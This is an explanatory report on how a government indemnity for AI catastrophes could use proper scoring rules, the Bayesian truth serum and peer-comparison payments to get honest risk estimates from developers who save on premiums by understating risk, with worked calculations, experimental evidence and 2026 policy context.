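# Paying AI developers for honest risk estimates when a lower estimate cuts their premium

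## Rewards for honest forecasts and premiums based on risk

An indemnity is a promise to pay damages that somebody else owes. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the United States government indemnifies nuclear power operators, and several researchers have proposed a similar arrangement for the companies that develop the most capable AI systems. The government would pay a developer's liability for a catastrophe up to a limit, the coverage L, in return for a fee. A fee proportional to the estimated probability of the catastrophe is called a risk-priced premium. Its advantage is that a developer who makes its systems safer pays less. But somebody has to supply the estimate, and the people who know most about a developer's systems work for the developer.

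Suppose a developer is covered for $100 billion, roughly the direct loss in a severe hypothetical scenario from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an insurance start-up, according to Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*. The developer believes that the probability of such a catastrophe this year is 1%. A government agency asks for the developer's estimate and multiplies it by the coverage to set the premium. An honest estimate costs the developer $1 billion, while an estimate of 0.5% costs $500 million and one of 0.1% costs $100 million. The agency would find a false estimate very hard to detect afterwards, because the year will probably pass without a catastrophe whichever estimate is right. The chance of that is 99% if the true probability of a catastrophe is 1%, and 99.9% if it is 0.1%.

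A developer that believes the risk is p but reports r shades its estimate by p − r and saves L × (p − r) on its premium. Statisticians and economists have known for decades how to pay forecasters so that they do best by reporting honestly, but their method assumes that forecasters don't also save money by reporting a lower risk.

### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a forecast and the later outcome into a payment. The rule is proper if reporting their true belief maximises forecasters' expected payment, and strictly proper if every other report lowers that expected payment. Dawid and Musio (2014), in *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules*, give the equivalent definition for penalties, in which honest reporting minimises the expected penalty.

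For a yes-or-no event, let y equal 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The quadratic rule, which goes back to a 1950 paper by the meteorologist Glenn Brier, takes this form in *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (2021):

quadratic score = 1 − (y − r)²

The other common choice is the logarithmic rule:

logarithmic score = ln r if the event happens, and ln(1 − r) if it does not

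Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of an event is 20%. Under the quadratic rule an honest report earns 1 − 0.8² = 0.36 if the event happens and 1 − 0.2² = 0.96 if it does not. Weighted by the forecaster's own belief, that comes to 0.2 × 0.36 + 0.8 × 0.96 = 0.84. Other reports do worse under both rules:

| Report | Expected quadratic score | Expected logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | minus infinity |
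| 10% | 0.83 | −0.54 |
| 20% (honest) | 0.84 | −0.50 |
| 30% | 0.83 | −0.53 |
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.69 |

The quadratic column peaks at the honest report because a forecaster who believes p and reports r has an expected score of 1 − p(1 − p) − (p − r)². The report affects only the last term, which is zero when r equals p and negative otherwise. Shading the report therefore lowers the expected score by the square of the difference between r and p. The logarithmic rule differs most at the extremes, because a forecaster who reports zero faces an unlimited penalty if the event happens.

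Both rules also work for rare events. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) applies a doubled version of the quadratic rule to events of low probability and, by setting the derivative to zero, finds that the expected score peaks at the same report. Doubling a score, or multiplying it by any other positive number, doesn't change which report is best. An agency can therefore make the reward as large as it likes by choosing the reward scale b, the sum of money by which it multiplies the score.

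All of this assumes that the expert cares only about the payment for the report and is indifferent to what the buyer does with the information. Lehmann (2024) states this assumption explicitly in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, a review of more than 25 ways to pay for honest answers. A weather forecaster may come close to meeting it. The developer in the example does not, because the buyer uses the report to set the developer's premium. The developer's payoff is the reward for the forecast minus the premium, b × score − r × L, which is highest when the developer reports a lower risk than it believes.

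### Catastrophes that leave nobody to score the forecast

A second difficulty would remain even if the forecast did not affect a premium. A scoring rule can reward a forecaster only if the outcome becomes known, someone pays the reward, and the forecaster is still around to collect it.

A forecaster's payment can be uncertain without discouraging honesty, provided the uncertainty is unrelated to the event being forecast. If an agency scores only one forecast in ten, chosen by lot, every expected score shrinks by the same factor, so an honest forecast still has the highest expected score. A catastrophe, however, removes the payment in exactly the case where a high forecast would have earned it. Suppose the forecaster collects a quadratic score if no catastrophe occurs and cannot collect anything if one does. If the forecaster believes the probability of catastrophe is p and reports r, the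 expected score is (1 − p)(1 − r²), which is highest at r = 0 whatever the forecaster believes. Lehmann gives the example of a manager who asks an employee for the probability that the firm will go bankrupt next quarter and will pay for accuracy after the quarter ends. The employee should answer zero, because the firm will pay only if it survives, and in that case zero earns the most.

Lehmann extends the argument to global catastrophes, since payments after one are unlikely to motivate an expert now, and to forecasts about the distant future, where even a small discount rate removes most of the reward's present value. How far this applies to an AI indemnity depends on the size of the disaster. A government would normally survive a loss of $100 billion and could still score the forecast, but it could not do so after a loss that overwhelmed the state.

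### The Bayesian truth serum

One way around the missing outcome is to compare people's reports with one another. Payments of this kind are peer-based scores. The best known is the Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec, an MIT professor of management and economics, published in 2004. Each respondent picks an answer to a multiple-choice question and also predicts what share of respondents will pick each answer. Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, give the score for an answer in plain words, which amount to this:

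information score = ln (actual share of respondents who gave the answer ÷ geometric mean of the shares they predicted for it)

The geometric mean of n numbers is the nth root of their product. An answer earns a positive score if it is more common than the respondents collectively predicted, and a negative score if it is rarer. The full version also scores respondents' predictions by the logarithmic rule, which gives them a reason to predict carefully.

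The link between "surprisingly common" answers and honest ones is that people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence about other people's. Suppose an agency asks a large group of experts whether the yearly risk from some class of AI system is at least 1%. Experts who think it is expect 50% of the group to say yes, while those who think the risk is lower expect only 20% to say yes. Both groups know they differ in this way.

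An expert in the first camp expects 50% of the group to answer "yes". This expert also expects the group's mean prediction of that share to be too low, because the other camp predicts only 20%, and the geometric mean of 50% and 20%, with the camps equal in size, is 31.6%. If so, "yes" scores ln(0.50 ÷ 0.316), or about 0.46, while "no" scores about −0.24, since its share would be 50% against a mean prediction of 63.2%. An expert in the second camp expects 20% yes and 80% no, weights the two camps' predictions accordingly, and gets about 0.09 for "no" and −0.18 for "yes". They cannot both be right about the group, but each expects to score higher by answering honestly, so neither has a reason to lie beforehand. Weaver and Prelec make the argument with a question about exaggerated tax deductions, where people who exaggerate their own think the practice is more common than honest filers do.

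The theorem behind this has conditions, and they are demanding.

Respondents must start from a common prior, meaning the same beliefs before each sees their private evidence, and they must update those beliefs by Bayes' rule. Weaver and Prelec doubt that such a prior is very realistic psychologically, and observe that like-minded people make quite different predictions. There must also be many respondents, so that no single answer moves the shares. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) reports a known counterexample with three respondents where honesty is not an equilibrium. *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (2016) adds conditional independence, which roughly means that the respondents' private evidence is related only through the facts they are trying to judge.

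The truth serum's most important condition for a survey of interested parties is that each respondent expects the others to be honest. Honesty is then a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, meaning that it is each respondent's best reply to the others' honesty. Under a proper scoring rule, honesty is the best policy whatever others do, which is why Lehmann advises against peer-based scores wherever the buyer can check the outcome. The truth serum also has dishonest equilibria that pay at least as well. In the version Weaver and Prelec describe, the survey is a zero-sum contest, so the average payment is the same however the group behaves, and a group that coordinated on a false answer would lose nothing overall.

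The truth serum is also limited to questions with a fixed set of answers, so an agency that wanted a probability would have to offer ranges, such as "0.1% to 1%". The incentive to answer honestly weakens when respondents already know how others answer. If both camps in the example had read a poll that put the yes share at 30%, both would predict 30%, and neither answer would be expected to be more common than predicted.

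### Trout's proposal for AI developers

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes applying the truth serum to AI indemnities. The paper starts from limited liability, the fact that a firm cannot pay more than it owns. A developer whose system causes damage far beyond its assets will go bankrupt and leave most of the bill to others, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to take care. Lawyers call such a party judgment-proof. Trout concedes that the government is judgment-proof too when the harm is an existential catastrophe. He proposes collecting the money before any damage occurs.

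Developers who train models above a threshold of effective compute, which is computation adjusted for the efficiency of the algorithms, would have to join the program. They would pay a fee for each training run based on its effective compute. A government agency would estimate how bad various disasters would be and survey public and private experts on how probable they are. Respondents would estimate the probability of a given type of disaster, within a given period, at a given amount of training compute. The agency would repeat the survey regularly, perhaps every year, and keep the fee scale fixed between surveys. Developers would be surveyed too, and any developer that skipped a survey could not train a new frontier model until the next one. Trout proposes spending part of the fees on safety research, with public money added to the projects that developers choose to fund.

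Trout's case for pricing by risk draws on the nuclear precedent. The American government set its indemnity fees for nuclear plants by multiplying each plant's maximum power output by a fixed number. An operator could lower the fee by building a smaller plant, but not by running the same plant more safely. A government agency could estimate the risks itself, but Trout expects this to be expensive and thinks the agency would struggle to learn what the well-funded companies know. He argues that a survey would also benefit the companies, because they could reveal what their private information implies about risk without revealing the information itself.

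Including developers in the survey brings the premium into conflict with the reward for honesty. Trout acknowledges that a developer "obviously has a conflicting incentive to lie" and can expect its competitors to lie as well. That expectation may be more damaging than the incentive, because the truth serum depends on respondents expecting each other to be honest. Trout would protect the truth serum by filling the survey with independent experts, so that developers are a small minority.

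This would also reduce the developer's temptation to understate its risk, though Trout does not put it that way. In the opening example, the developer's report is the whole estimate. If the agency instead took a plain average of a hundred answers, the developer's report would carry one-hundredth of the weight, and lowering its reported risk from 1% to 0.5% would save it $5 million rather than $500 million. That is still large compared with an ordinary survey payment, and the saving grows if several developers lower their reports together.

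Trout offers two remedies for the conflict of interest. The agency could raise the truth serum's payout dramatically, until it outweighs what a developer saves on its fee by giving a lower estimate, or it could exclude a developer's own estimate when calculating that developer's fee. He doesn't specify how large the increase should be. Existing experiments don't settle the matter either, since they involved small stakes and Lehmann judges the evidence for such mechanisms sparse and generally weak.

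Trout also proposes that the agency fine collusion heavily, reward whistleblowers modestly, and bar participants from polling experts shortly before the official survey. The polling ban probably solves only part of the problem of public information, because large surveys of AI researchers about catastrophic risk have already been published. Trout cites one of them.

### Government indemnity for AI in late 2026

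As of early December 2026, the United States appears to have no government indemnity for AI catastrophes in force and no bill before Congress to create one. The fullest recent recommendation for one is in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. It recommends that Congress prepare a layered federal backstop on the Price-Anderson model but hold it in reserve until better data on losses exist. It cites a sketch by a coalition around AIUC in which private parties would bear roughly the first $500 million of a loss, an industry-funded pool would cover a further layer in the low tens of billions, and the federal government would pay only for losses above that.

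The Trump administration has been moving the other way. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that the government would not become a "liability shield" for AI companies (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*). He complained that the companies were warning of a possible extinction-level event while asking for relief from liability. The administration prefers to rely on existing liability law, but Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, found legal experts unsure whether that law makes the developer or the user pay. This would have to be settled before an indemnity could work, because an indemnity covers only what a developer owes. Trout's companion paper, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), proposes making developers strictly and exclusively liable up to a cap, which would settle it.

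*White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* (Eastland, 2026) reports that in November officials from the president's AI task force recommended that agencies ease liability to get companies to disclose incidents. This is very different from promising to pay for a catastrophe. Some Democrats in Congress want developers to face more liability. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a House draft that would make it easier for injured people to sue developers.

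Other proposals would rely more on private insurance. In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, Dattani (2026) argues for a mutual, an insurer that the frontier AI companies would own together. Trout, who has since joined AIUC as a research fellow, now favours a mutual too, but in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026) he keeps compulsory coverage in case the companies fail to form one. These schemes would still need an estimate of the risk. In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter (2026) would get one by having the government require insurers to price hypothetical AI disasters, as it already does with terrorist attacks.

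Trout is still working on the federal version. He expects the government to end up as insurer of last resort whether it plans to or not, and he is recruiting researchers to help design a backstop that would not simply subsidise the industry. On the project's page, he calls forecasting losses well enough to charge premiums based on risk "the critical challenge".

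## How large a reward tied to the catastrophe would have to be

A developer has a stake in the event if a catastrophe would make it lose customers, reputation or assets that the indemnity does not protect. It has a stake in the report if the number it gives changes what somebody else charges it, as with a risk-priced premium. Proper scoring rules work fairly well with a stake in the event but badly with a stake in the report.

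### A stake in the event and a stake in the report

*Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities* (Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld, 1999) reprints a 1988 analysis by Joseph Kadane and Robert Winkler of how an expert's stake in an event affects the probability the expert reports. The analysis covers three ways of eliciting that probability, which are scoring rules, lotteries and promissory notes. If the expert is risk-neutral, meaning that an extra dollar is worth the same to them however rich or poor the outcome leaves them, all three methods produce an honest answer despite the stake. If an extra dollar is worth more to the expert in bad times than in good ones, the stake can distort the answer under any of the three.

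Suppose a catastrophe would cost a risk-neutral developer $20 billion that nobody reimburses. The developer loses that sum whether it reported 1% or 0.1%, so the possible loss lowers its expected payoff by the same amount at every report, and an honest report is still its best choice.

A premium works the other way round. The developer owes it whether or not the catastrophe happens, but the amount depends on the report.

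Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, studied this second kind of stake, which he believed earlier work on scoring rules had not addressed. In his example, a mayor asks the local weather forecaster for the chance of rain before deciding whether to hold a ceremony in the park or rent a banquet hall. The forecaster is related to the owner of the hall and may get a small kickback. An ordinary scoring rule still rewards accuracy, but if the honest forecast is just below the figure at which the mayor would move indoors, the forecaster does better by adding a few percentage points. An AI developer has a similar incentive to misreport, but its gain grows steadily as it lowers its risk estimate.

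### How far a developer would shade its report

The size of the distortion follows from a short calculation. Let w be the own-report weight, the share of the developer's premium estimate that comes from its own report. It is 1 if the agency simply takes the developer's word and 0 if the agency ignores it. The part of the premium that the developer controls is w × L × r. A risk-neutral developer chooses the report r that maximises

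expected payoff = b × expected score − w × L × r

where b is the reward scale and L the coverage, as before. The rest of the premium and any stake in the event drop out, because the report does not change them.

Take the quadratic rule first. Shading lowers the expected score by the square of p − r, so it costs the developer b × (p − r)² in expected reward and saves it w × L × (p − r) in premium. Imagine the developer starting from an honest report and lowering it in tiny steps. Every step saves the same amount of premium. The first step costs almost nothing, because the square of a tiny number is far smaller still, but each further step costs more than the one before. The cost of the next step, per unit of probability, is 2b × (p − r). The developer stops when the next step would cost as much as it saves, which is where 2b × (p − r) = w × L. Rearranged, this gives

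quadratic rule: p − r = wL / (2b)

The developer shades its report by the same amount whatever it believes, unless the formula gives a figure larger than p. In that case it reports zero, since it cannot report less. Doubling b halves the shading, but no finite reward removes it completely, because reporting slightly below p costs the developer almost nothing.

Under the logarithmic rule, the expected score is p × ln r + (1 − p) × ln(1 − r). Raising the report slightly improves the score at a rate of 1/r if the catastrophe happens, which the developer thinks has probability p, and worsens it at a rate of 1/(1 − r) if it does not, which has probability 1 − p. The net effect is p/r − (1 − p)/(1 − r), and putting the two fractions over a common denominator turns this into (p − r) / (r(1 − r)). The developer again stops where b times this rate equals w × L:

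logarithmic rule: p − r = wL × r(1 − r) / b

For a rare event, 1 − r is almost 1, so the shading is close to a fixed fraction, wL/b, of the report. At a given reward scale, a developer would understate a 1% risk by roughly the same percentage as a 0.1% risk.

### The $100 billion example

In the opening example, L is $100 billion, p is 1% and w is 1. Suppose the agency sets the reward scale equal to the coverage.

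Under the quadratic rule, the formula gives shading of 50 percentage points, more than the developer's honest estimate of 1%, so the developer reports zero. This lowers its expected reward by $10 million ($100 billion × 0.01²) and its premium by $1 billion.

The logarithmic rule does better, but the developer still reports only about 0.5%, half its true estimate. Compared with an honest report, this saves it about $500 million in premium and loses it about $190 million in expected reward. It doesn't report an even lower figure because the expected penalty rises without limit as the report approaches zero.

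| Reward scale b | Report under the quadratic rule | Report under the logarithmic rule | Charge after a catastrophe, logarithmic rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 0 | 0.50% | $530 billion |
| $890 billion | 0 | 0.90% | $4.2 trillion |
| $5 trillion | 0 | 0.98% | $23 trillion |
| $10 trillion | 0.50% | 0.99% | $46 trillion |
| $50 trillion | 0.90% | 0.998% | $230 trillion |

An agency that accepts an error of 0.1 percentage points would want a developer whose honest estimate is 1% to report at least 0.9%. Under the quadratic rule, this requires a reward scale, b, of $50 trillion, and the developer reports zero until b exceeds $5 trillion. Under the logarithmic rule, the required scale is about $890 billion. The required scale under either rule falls in proportion if the premium depends less on the developer's own report.

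The scale b is $890 billion, far less than $50 trillion, but the developer's payment is a multiple of b. If the catastrophe happens, a developer that reported a 0.9% risk owes 4.7 times b, or about $4.2 trillion, because the natural logarithm of 0.009 is about −4.7. That is 42 times the liability that the indemnity was meant to cover, and this calculation doesn't address whether anyone could collect it.

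### Why the logarithmic rule does better for rare events

The logarithmic rule is more sensitive than the quadratic rule to differences between small probabilities. If the catastrophe happens, the quadratic score is 0.0199 for a developer that reported a 1% risk and zero for one that reported no risk, which is almost the same on a scale from 0 to 1. The logarithmic score is −4.6 for a report of 1%, −6.9 for 0.1% and minus infinity for zero.

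*Eliciting Beliefs* (Armantier and Treich, 2010) uses a general result that makes the comparison exact. Every proper scoring rule for a yes-or-no event corresponds to some convex curve g. If a forecaster believes the probability is p and reports r, the expected score changes with the report at the rate (p − r) × g″(r). The more sharply the curve bends, the larger g″ is and the more expected score the forecaster loses by moving away from an honest report. For the quadratic rule, g″ is 2 everywhere. For the logarithmic rule, it is 1/(r(1 − r)), which is 4 at a report of 50% but about 112 at a report of 0.9%. The last figure is 56 times the quadratic one, which accounts for the gap between $50 trillion under the quadratic rule and $890 billion under the logarithmic rule.

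The gap between the two rules widens as the event becomes rarer. If the developer believed the risk was 0.1% and the agency wanted a report within 10% of that figure, the quadratic rule would need a reward scale of $500 trillion. The logarithmic rule would need about $900 billion, hardly more than before, although the charge after a catastrophe would rise to about $6.3 trillion.

*A Penny for Your Thoughts* (Schlag, Tremewan and van der Weele, 2014), a survey of methods for eliciting beliefs, mentions the economist Reinhard Selten's old criticism that the logarithmic rule is much too sensitive to small errors about small probabilities. That sensitivity is useful when the forecast sets a premium for a rare disaster. But in practice experimenters usually have to cap the penalty, because nobody can pay an infinite one, and the survey notes that the rule is no longer strictly proper once it has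 a cap.

Comparing reward scales also overstates the advantage of the logarithmic rule. A quadratic score always lies between 0 and 1, but a logarithmic score can fall as far below zero as the report allows, so each dollar of b produces a larger penalty under the logarithmic rule. A fairer comparison is the swing, the difference between the developer's payoff if the catastrophe happens and its payoff if it does not. Counting only the reward, the swing at a report of 0.9% is about $49 trillion under the quadratic rule and $4.2 trillion under the logarithmic one, a ratio of about 12, compared with 56 for the reward scales.

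An agency can add any fixed sum to the developer's reward without changing which report is best for the developer. The sum determines how much of the swing falls on the developer and how much on the treasury, but it doesn't make the swing smaller. With no addition, a developer that reports 0.9% under the logarithmic rule pays about $8 billion in a year without a catastrophe and $4.2 trillion after one. If the agency adds $50 billion, the developer receives about $42 billion in a year without a catastrophe and pays a little over $4.1 trillion after one, so it roughly breaks even on the reward over the long run. If the agency adds $4.2 trillion, the developer never pays anything, but the treasury owes it about $4.2 trillion in every year without a catastrophe. The quadratic rule in its usual form is already close to that extreme, since the treasury would pay nearly $50 trillion in each such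 year.

### When a lower report clears a regulatory threshold

A lower estimate can also save a developer a lump sum if it avoids a regulatory threshold. Suppose a regulator requires any developer whose estimated risk is above 1% to do extra testing and wait until it is finished, and that complying would cost one developer $5 billion. The developer believes its risk is 2%. Reporting slightly less than 2% saves it nothing, but reporting 1% saves it the full $5 billion.

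The agency now has to compare the whole cost of the lie with the whole gain. Under the quadratic rule, understating the risk by one percentage point lowers the expected reward by b × 0.01², or a ten-thousandth of b. For that to reach $5 billion, b has to be $50 trillion. Under the logarithmic rule, the expected score falls by

0.02 × ln(0.02 ÷ 0.01) + 0.98 × ln(0.98 ÷ 0.99) ≈ 0.0039

so b has to be about $1.3 trillion. At that scale the lie improves the developer's reward by about $13 billion if no catastrophe occurs and worsens it by nearly $900 billion if one does. With the probabilities at 98% and 2%, the expected loss comes to $5 billion, which just cancels the saving.

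A threshold is in one way easier to deal with than a premium, because a finite reward can make this developer completely honest. But the reward has to be much larger for developers closer to the threshold. A developer that believed the risk was 1.5% would gain the same $5 billion from a lie half as large. Preventing that lie would take a reward of $200 trillion under the quadratic rule and about $4.6 trillion under the logarithmic one. For a developer that believed the risk was 1.1%, even the logarithmic rule would need about $100 trillion. Whatever scale the agency picks, some developers just above the threshold will gain by reporting that they are just below it.

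Under the quadratic rule, the largest lie that an outside gain G can make worthwhile is √(G/b). An outside gain is anything the reporter gets from a false report apart from the reward for honesty. Boutilier proves a similar bound for any rule with enough curvature, where the gain is whatever part of the expert's interest the buyer has failed to allow for. He also argues that small lies near the threshold do little harm, because a decision-maker who has chosen the threshold well is indifferent between the two decisions there. This is reassuring about a developer that believes the risk is 1.1% and reports 1%, but not about one that believes it is 2%. The argument also assumes that the regulator set the threshold where the two decisions are equally good, which may not be true of a threshold written into law.

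### What larger payments do to cautious forecasters

All the figures so far assume a risk-neutral developer, for whom a larger reward always brings the report closer to the truth. For a risk-averse forecaster, a larger reward can push the report further from the truth.

A proper scoring rule is a gamble, because someone who reports a low probability is paid more if the event does not happen than if it does. A cautious forecaster can make the gamble safer by moving the report towards one half, which narrows the gap between the two payments but lowers the expected reward. Armantier and Treich show that risk-averse forecasters do best to behave like this under all the common scoring rules. Their equations imply that the odds a forecaster reports equal the odds the forecaster believes, multiplied by the value of an extra dollar if the event happens relative to its value if the event does not.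 If a developer believes that the risk is 1%, and an extra dollar would be worth twice as much to it after a catastrophe as in an ordinary year, then its best report (leaving the premium aside) is about 2%.

Raising the reward scale, b, can affect the forecaster's report in two opposing ways. A larger b leaves the forecaster poorer after the event relative to a quiet year, so an extra dollar after the event may become relatively more valuable and the report may move further from the forecaster's belief. But at least where the rule only pays out and never charges, larger payments also leave the forecaster richer in both cases, which may make them more willing to take risks. Which effect is stronger depends on relative risk aversion, roughly a person's reluctance to gamble a given share of their income. If relative risk aversion rises with income, larger payments distort reports more, and if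 it falls, they distort them less. If it is constant, the two effects cancel and the size of the payment makes no difference.

Armantier and Treich tested this in Ouagadougou, Burkina Faso, in June 2009 and published the study in 2013. They chose the city partly because the exchange rate let them offer sums that mattered. Their 301 subjects were current or former university students. Each subject considered 30 events involving the roll of two ten-sided dice, with true probabilities between 3% and 90%. For each event, the subject chose one of 149 pairs of payments calculated from the quadratic rule. One payment applied if the event happened and the other if it did not, so every choice corresponded to a reported probability. At the end of a session, the experimenter drew one event at random, rolled the dice and paid each subject according to their choice for that event.

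Subjects in the control group could earn at most 4,000 CFA francs, a little under $9. A second group faced the same table with every payment multiplied by ten, so the top prize of 40,000 francs was slightly more than a graduate's average monthly starting salary. A third group saw the larger payments but knew that they were hypothetical and that everyone would receive a flat 3,000 francs.

Armantier and Treich summarised each group's answers by a slope, which measures how much reports rose when the true probability rose, at the point where the reports were right on average. An honest group would have a slope of 1. For the simplest events, the slope was 0.74 in the control group and 0.29 in the group with tenfold payments. The researchers had expected no difference between these two groups because they had made the common assumption of constant relative risk aversion. The slope was 0.90 in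 the group with hypothetical payments, whose answers were less biased than the control group's but noisier.

Their data on extreme reports are more relevant to catastrophes. Two of the ten simplest events had true probabilities of 3% and 5%, and none was above 90%, so an honest subject would have given two reports outside the range from about 7% to 93%. The control group averaged 1.07 such reports per subject, while the group with tenfold payments averaged 0.02, or one report from all 43 people. When paid more for accuracy, these subjects almost never reported that anything was very unlikely. Schlag and colleagues cite a 1973 experiment in which steeper incentives also made reports less extreme.

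Two further groups received a bonus of 2,000 or 8,000 francs if the event happened, whatever they had reported. The bonus makes an extra franc less valuable to a risk-averse person if the event happens, so the theory predicts lower reports, and the researchers found them. The probability at which reports were right on average fell from 48% in the control group to about 43% with the small bonus and 39% with the large one. The theory implied a stronger effect, with the small bonus lowering that probability to 25%. For the least likely events, the researchers' graphs showed no obvious difference.

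A catastrophe is a loss to the developer rather than a bonus, so the same theory predicts that a risk-averse developer would overstate the risk. If it reports a higher risk, it receives more, or pays less, in the year of a catastrophe, when it most needs the money, so the forecast acts as a kind of insurance. The premium pushes the other way by rewarding a lower report, but an agency could not rely on the two effects cancelling out.

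Under the logarithmic rule with a reward scale of $890 billion, a risk-neutral developer that believes the risk is 2% will report about 1.8%. A developer that believes the risk is 1% will report about the same if a dollar is worth twice as much to it after a catastrophe. If every developer were risk-neutral, the agency could use the shading formula to work out each developer's belief from its report. If some may be risk-averse, the agency would also need to know how risk-averse they are and what stakes they hold elsewhere. Armantier and Treich think an outsider usually can't observe such stakes. They also found that subjects who could place a side bet on an event tended to bet heavily on the most likely events and report lower probabilities for them, using the scoring rule to insure the bet.

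It is hard to say how much of this applies to companies. The subjects were individuals rolling dice, and a company whose shareholders hold many other investments may be much closer to risk-neutral than a student is. But the largest sum in the experiment was about a month's pay, and a swing of $4.2 trillion would be a far greater gamble for any company. The experiment is better evidence that larger rewards can backfire than of how badly they would backfire for an AI developer.

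In theory, the agency can overcome risk aversion by paying in lottery tickets instead of money, so that a better score means a better chance of winning one fixed prize. Anyone who prefers the prize to nothing then wants the highest possible chance of winning, however cautious they are. Schlag and van der Weele (2013), in *Eliciting Probabilities, Means, Medians, Variances and Covariances without Assuming Risk Neutrality*, prove that no scheme of fixed money payments can guarantee an honest probability from an expert whose attitude to risk is unknown, so some randomness of this kind is unavoidable.

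However, lottery tickets are a poor fit for a risk-priced premium. A chance of winning must lie between zero and one, so the method needs a rule with bounded scores. That excludes the logarithmic rule, the cheaper of the two for rare events. Armantier and Treich add that the method works only if all the expert's gains and losses are in tickets, but a developer that lowers its premium saves dollars.

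The other traditional remedy is to keep the payments small. The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti argued that people behave as if they were risk-neutral when the sums are small enough, so an interviewer can ignore their attitude to risk. Kadane and Winkler (1987), in *De Finetti's Methods of Elicitation*, found that the expert's wealth apart from these payments must also be independent of the event. Even if a developer met that condition, small payments would not offset what it could save on its premium by reporting a lower risk. With a reward scale of $1 million and the logarithmic rule, a risk-neutral developer that believed the risk was 1% would report a risk of about one in ten million.

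## The view that the reward can be made large enough

A reward tied to a catastrophe runs into the trillions because the agency must provide the whole incentive in the rare year when one happens. Scoring developers against other people's reports avoids this, because every survey produces those reports and the agency can pay every year. Two developers whose estimates of a catastrophe differ by one percentage point may also differ by much more in what they expect their peers to report. This is the best argument for Trout's suggestion of raising the truth serum's payout until it outweighs the saving on the fee.

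In the earlier truth-serum example, an expert who thought the yearly risk was at least 1% expected to score about 0.7 points less by falsely answering "no". If a developer in that position would save $1 billion by lying, the agency can cancel the saving by paying a little under $1.5 billion per point. That is a lot of money, but a large AI company or a government could pay it.

### The cheapest payments that make honesty pay

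Jurca and Faltings (2006), in *Minimum Payments that Reward Honest Reputation Feedback*, worked out how small such payments can be. They studied online review sites, where a customer may gain by lying. For instance, a customer who gives a good plumber a bad review may find the plumber cheaper and easier to book next time. The site can't observe the plumber's work, so it pays each reviewer according to how the review compares with another customer's.

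Suppose a buyer has seen quality j and considers reporting h instead. Honesty is the better choice, provided the other customer is honest, if

sum over k of Pr(k | j) × [pay(j, k) − pay(h, k)] > gain(j, h)

Here k is the other customer's report, Pr(k | j) is the probability of that report given what the buyer saw, and pay(j, k) is the payment for reporting j when the other customer reports k. The left side is the expected payment that the buyer loses by lying, and the right side is the outside gain from the lie. This condition must hold for every possible lie. The expected payment for an honest review must also make up for the effort of writing it, and in the basic version no payment may be negative.

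All these conditions and the site's average cost are linear in the payments, so finding the cheapest payments is a linear program. This is a standard type of problem, which an ordinary laptop in 2006 could solve in about half a second for 16 levels of quality.

The alternative is to multiply the scores from an ordinary scoring rule. The buyer's report implies a forecast of the other customer's report, and the site scores that forecast. For each possible lie, the site divides the buyer's outside gain by the expected loss in score, and it uses the largest ratio as the multiplier. If the lie with the largest ratio gains the buyer $1 billion and lowers the expected score by a tenth of a point, the multiplier is $10 billion per point.

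Jurca and Faltings compare the two methods using the example of a plumber. Buyers believe that the plumber is good with probability 80%. A good plumber does satisfactory work 90% of the time and a bad one 20% of the time. A buyer who got good work expects the next customer to be satisfied with probability 86%, while a buyer who got bad work expects this with probability 43%. On a job priced at 1, a buyer gains 0.06 by falsely reporting bad work and 0.02 by falsely reporting good work, and writing a review costs 0.01.

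The cheapest scheme pays 0.086 when both customers report good work, 0.1 when both report bad work, and nothing when they disagree. (The paper lists the 0.1 beside a different pair of reports, but its conditions hold only if the 0.1 is paid for two bad reports.) The expected cost is 0.07, or 7% of the price of the job. Scaled scoring rules cost more: 0.17 for the spherical rule, 0.19 for the quadratic and 0.22 for the logarithmic. In 2,000 randomly generated settings, scoring rules were also two to three times as expensive as the cheapest payments.

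In the plumber example, comparing each review with two others instead of one lowers the cost to 0.055, and comparing it with three lowers the cost to 0.052. The site can also discard some of the reviews that other customers contradict, while still paying for them. This makes a lie less likely to bring its outside gain, and the cost falls to 0.02.

Unlike a review site, an agency that priced an indemnity would know how much a developer saves by reporting a lower risk, because the agency would set the premium. Where the gain from lying is uncertain, Jurca and Faltings fix the budget and look for the largest gain it can withstand. In the plumber example, a budget of 0.07 keeps buyers honest as long as no lie gains them more than 0.047.

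### A bet on what another expert will report

The same method gives simple figures for a premium. Suppose a developer has private evidence, called its signal, of either high or low risk, and reporting low saves it $1 billion. The agency compares the developer's report with that of one honest peer, whose signal matches the developer's 60% of the time.

A developer that reports high makes no bet. One that reports low pays $3 billion if the peer reports high and receives $2 billion if the peer reports low. If the developer's signal is low, reporting low breaks even on average, because 0.6 × $2 billion equals 0.4 × $3 billion. If its signal is high, reporting low loses $1 billion on average (0.6 × $3 billion − 0.4 × $2 billion). This loss cancels the saving, and slightly larger stakes would make lying lose money overall.

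If m is the chance of a match and G is the outside gain, the developer must pay G × m / (2m − 1) when the peer reports high and receive G × (1 − m) / (2m − 1) when the peer reports low. As m approaches one half, both sums grow without limit:

| Chance that the two signals match | Developer pays if the peer reports high | Developer receives if the peer reports low |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | $1.1 billion | $0.1 billion |
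| 60% | $3 billion | $2 billion |
| 52% | $13 billion | $12 billion |
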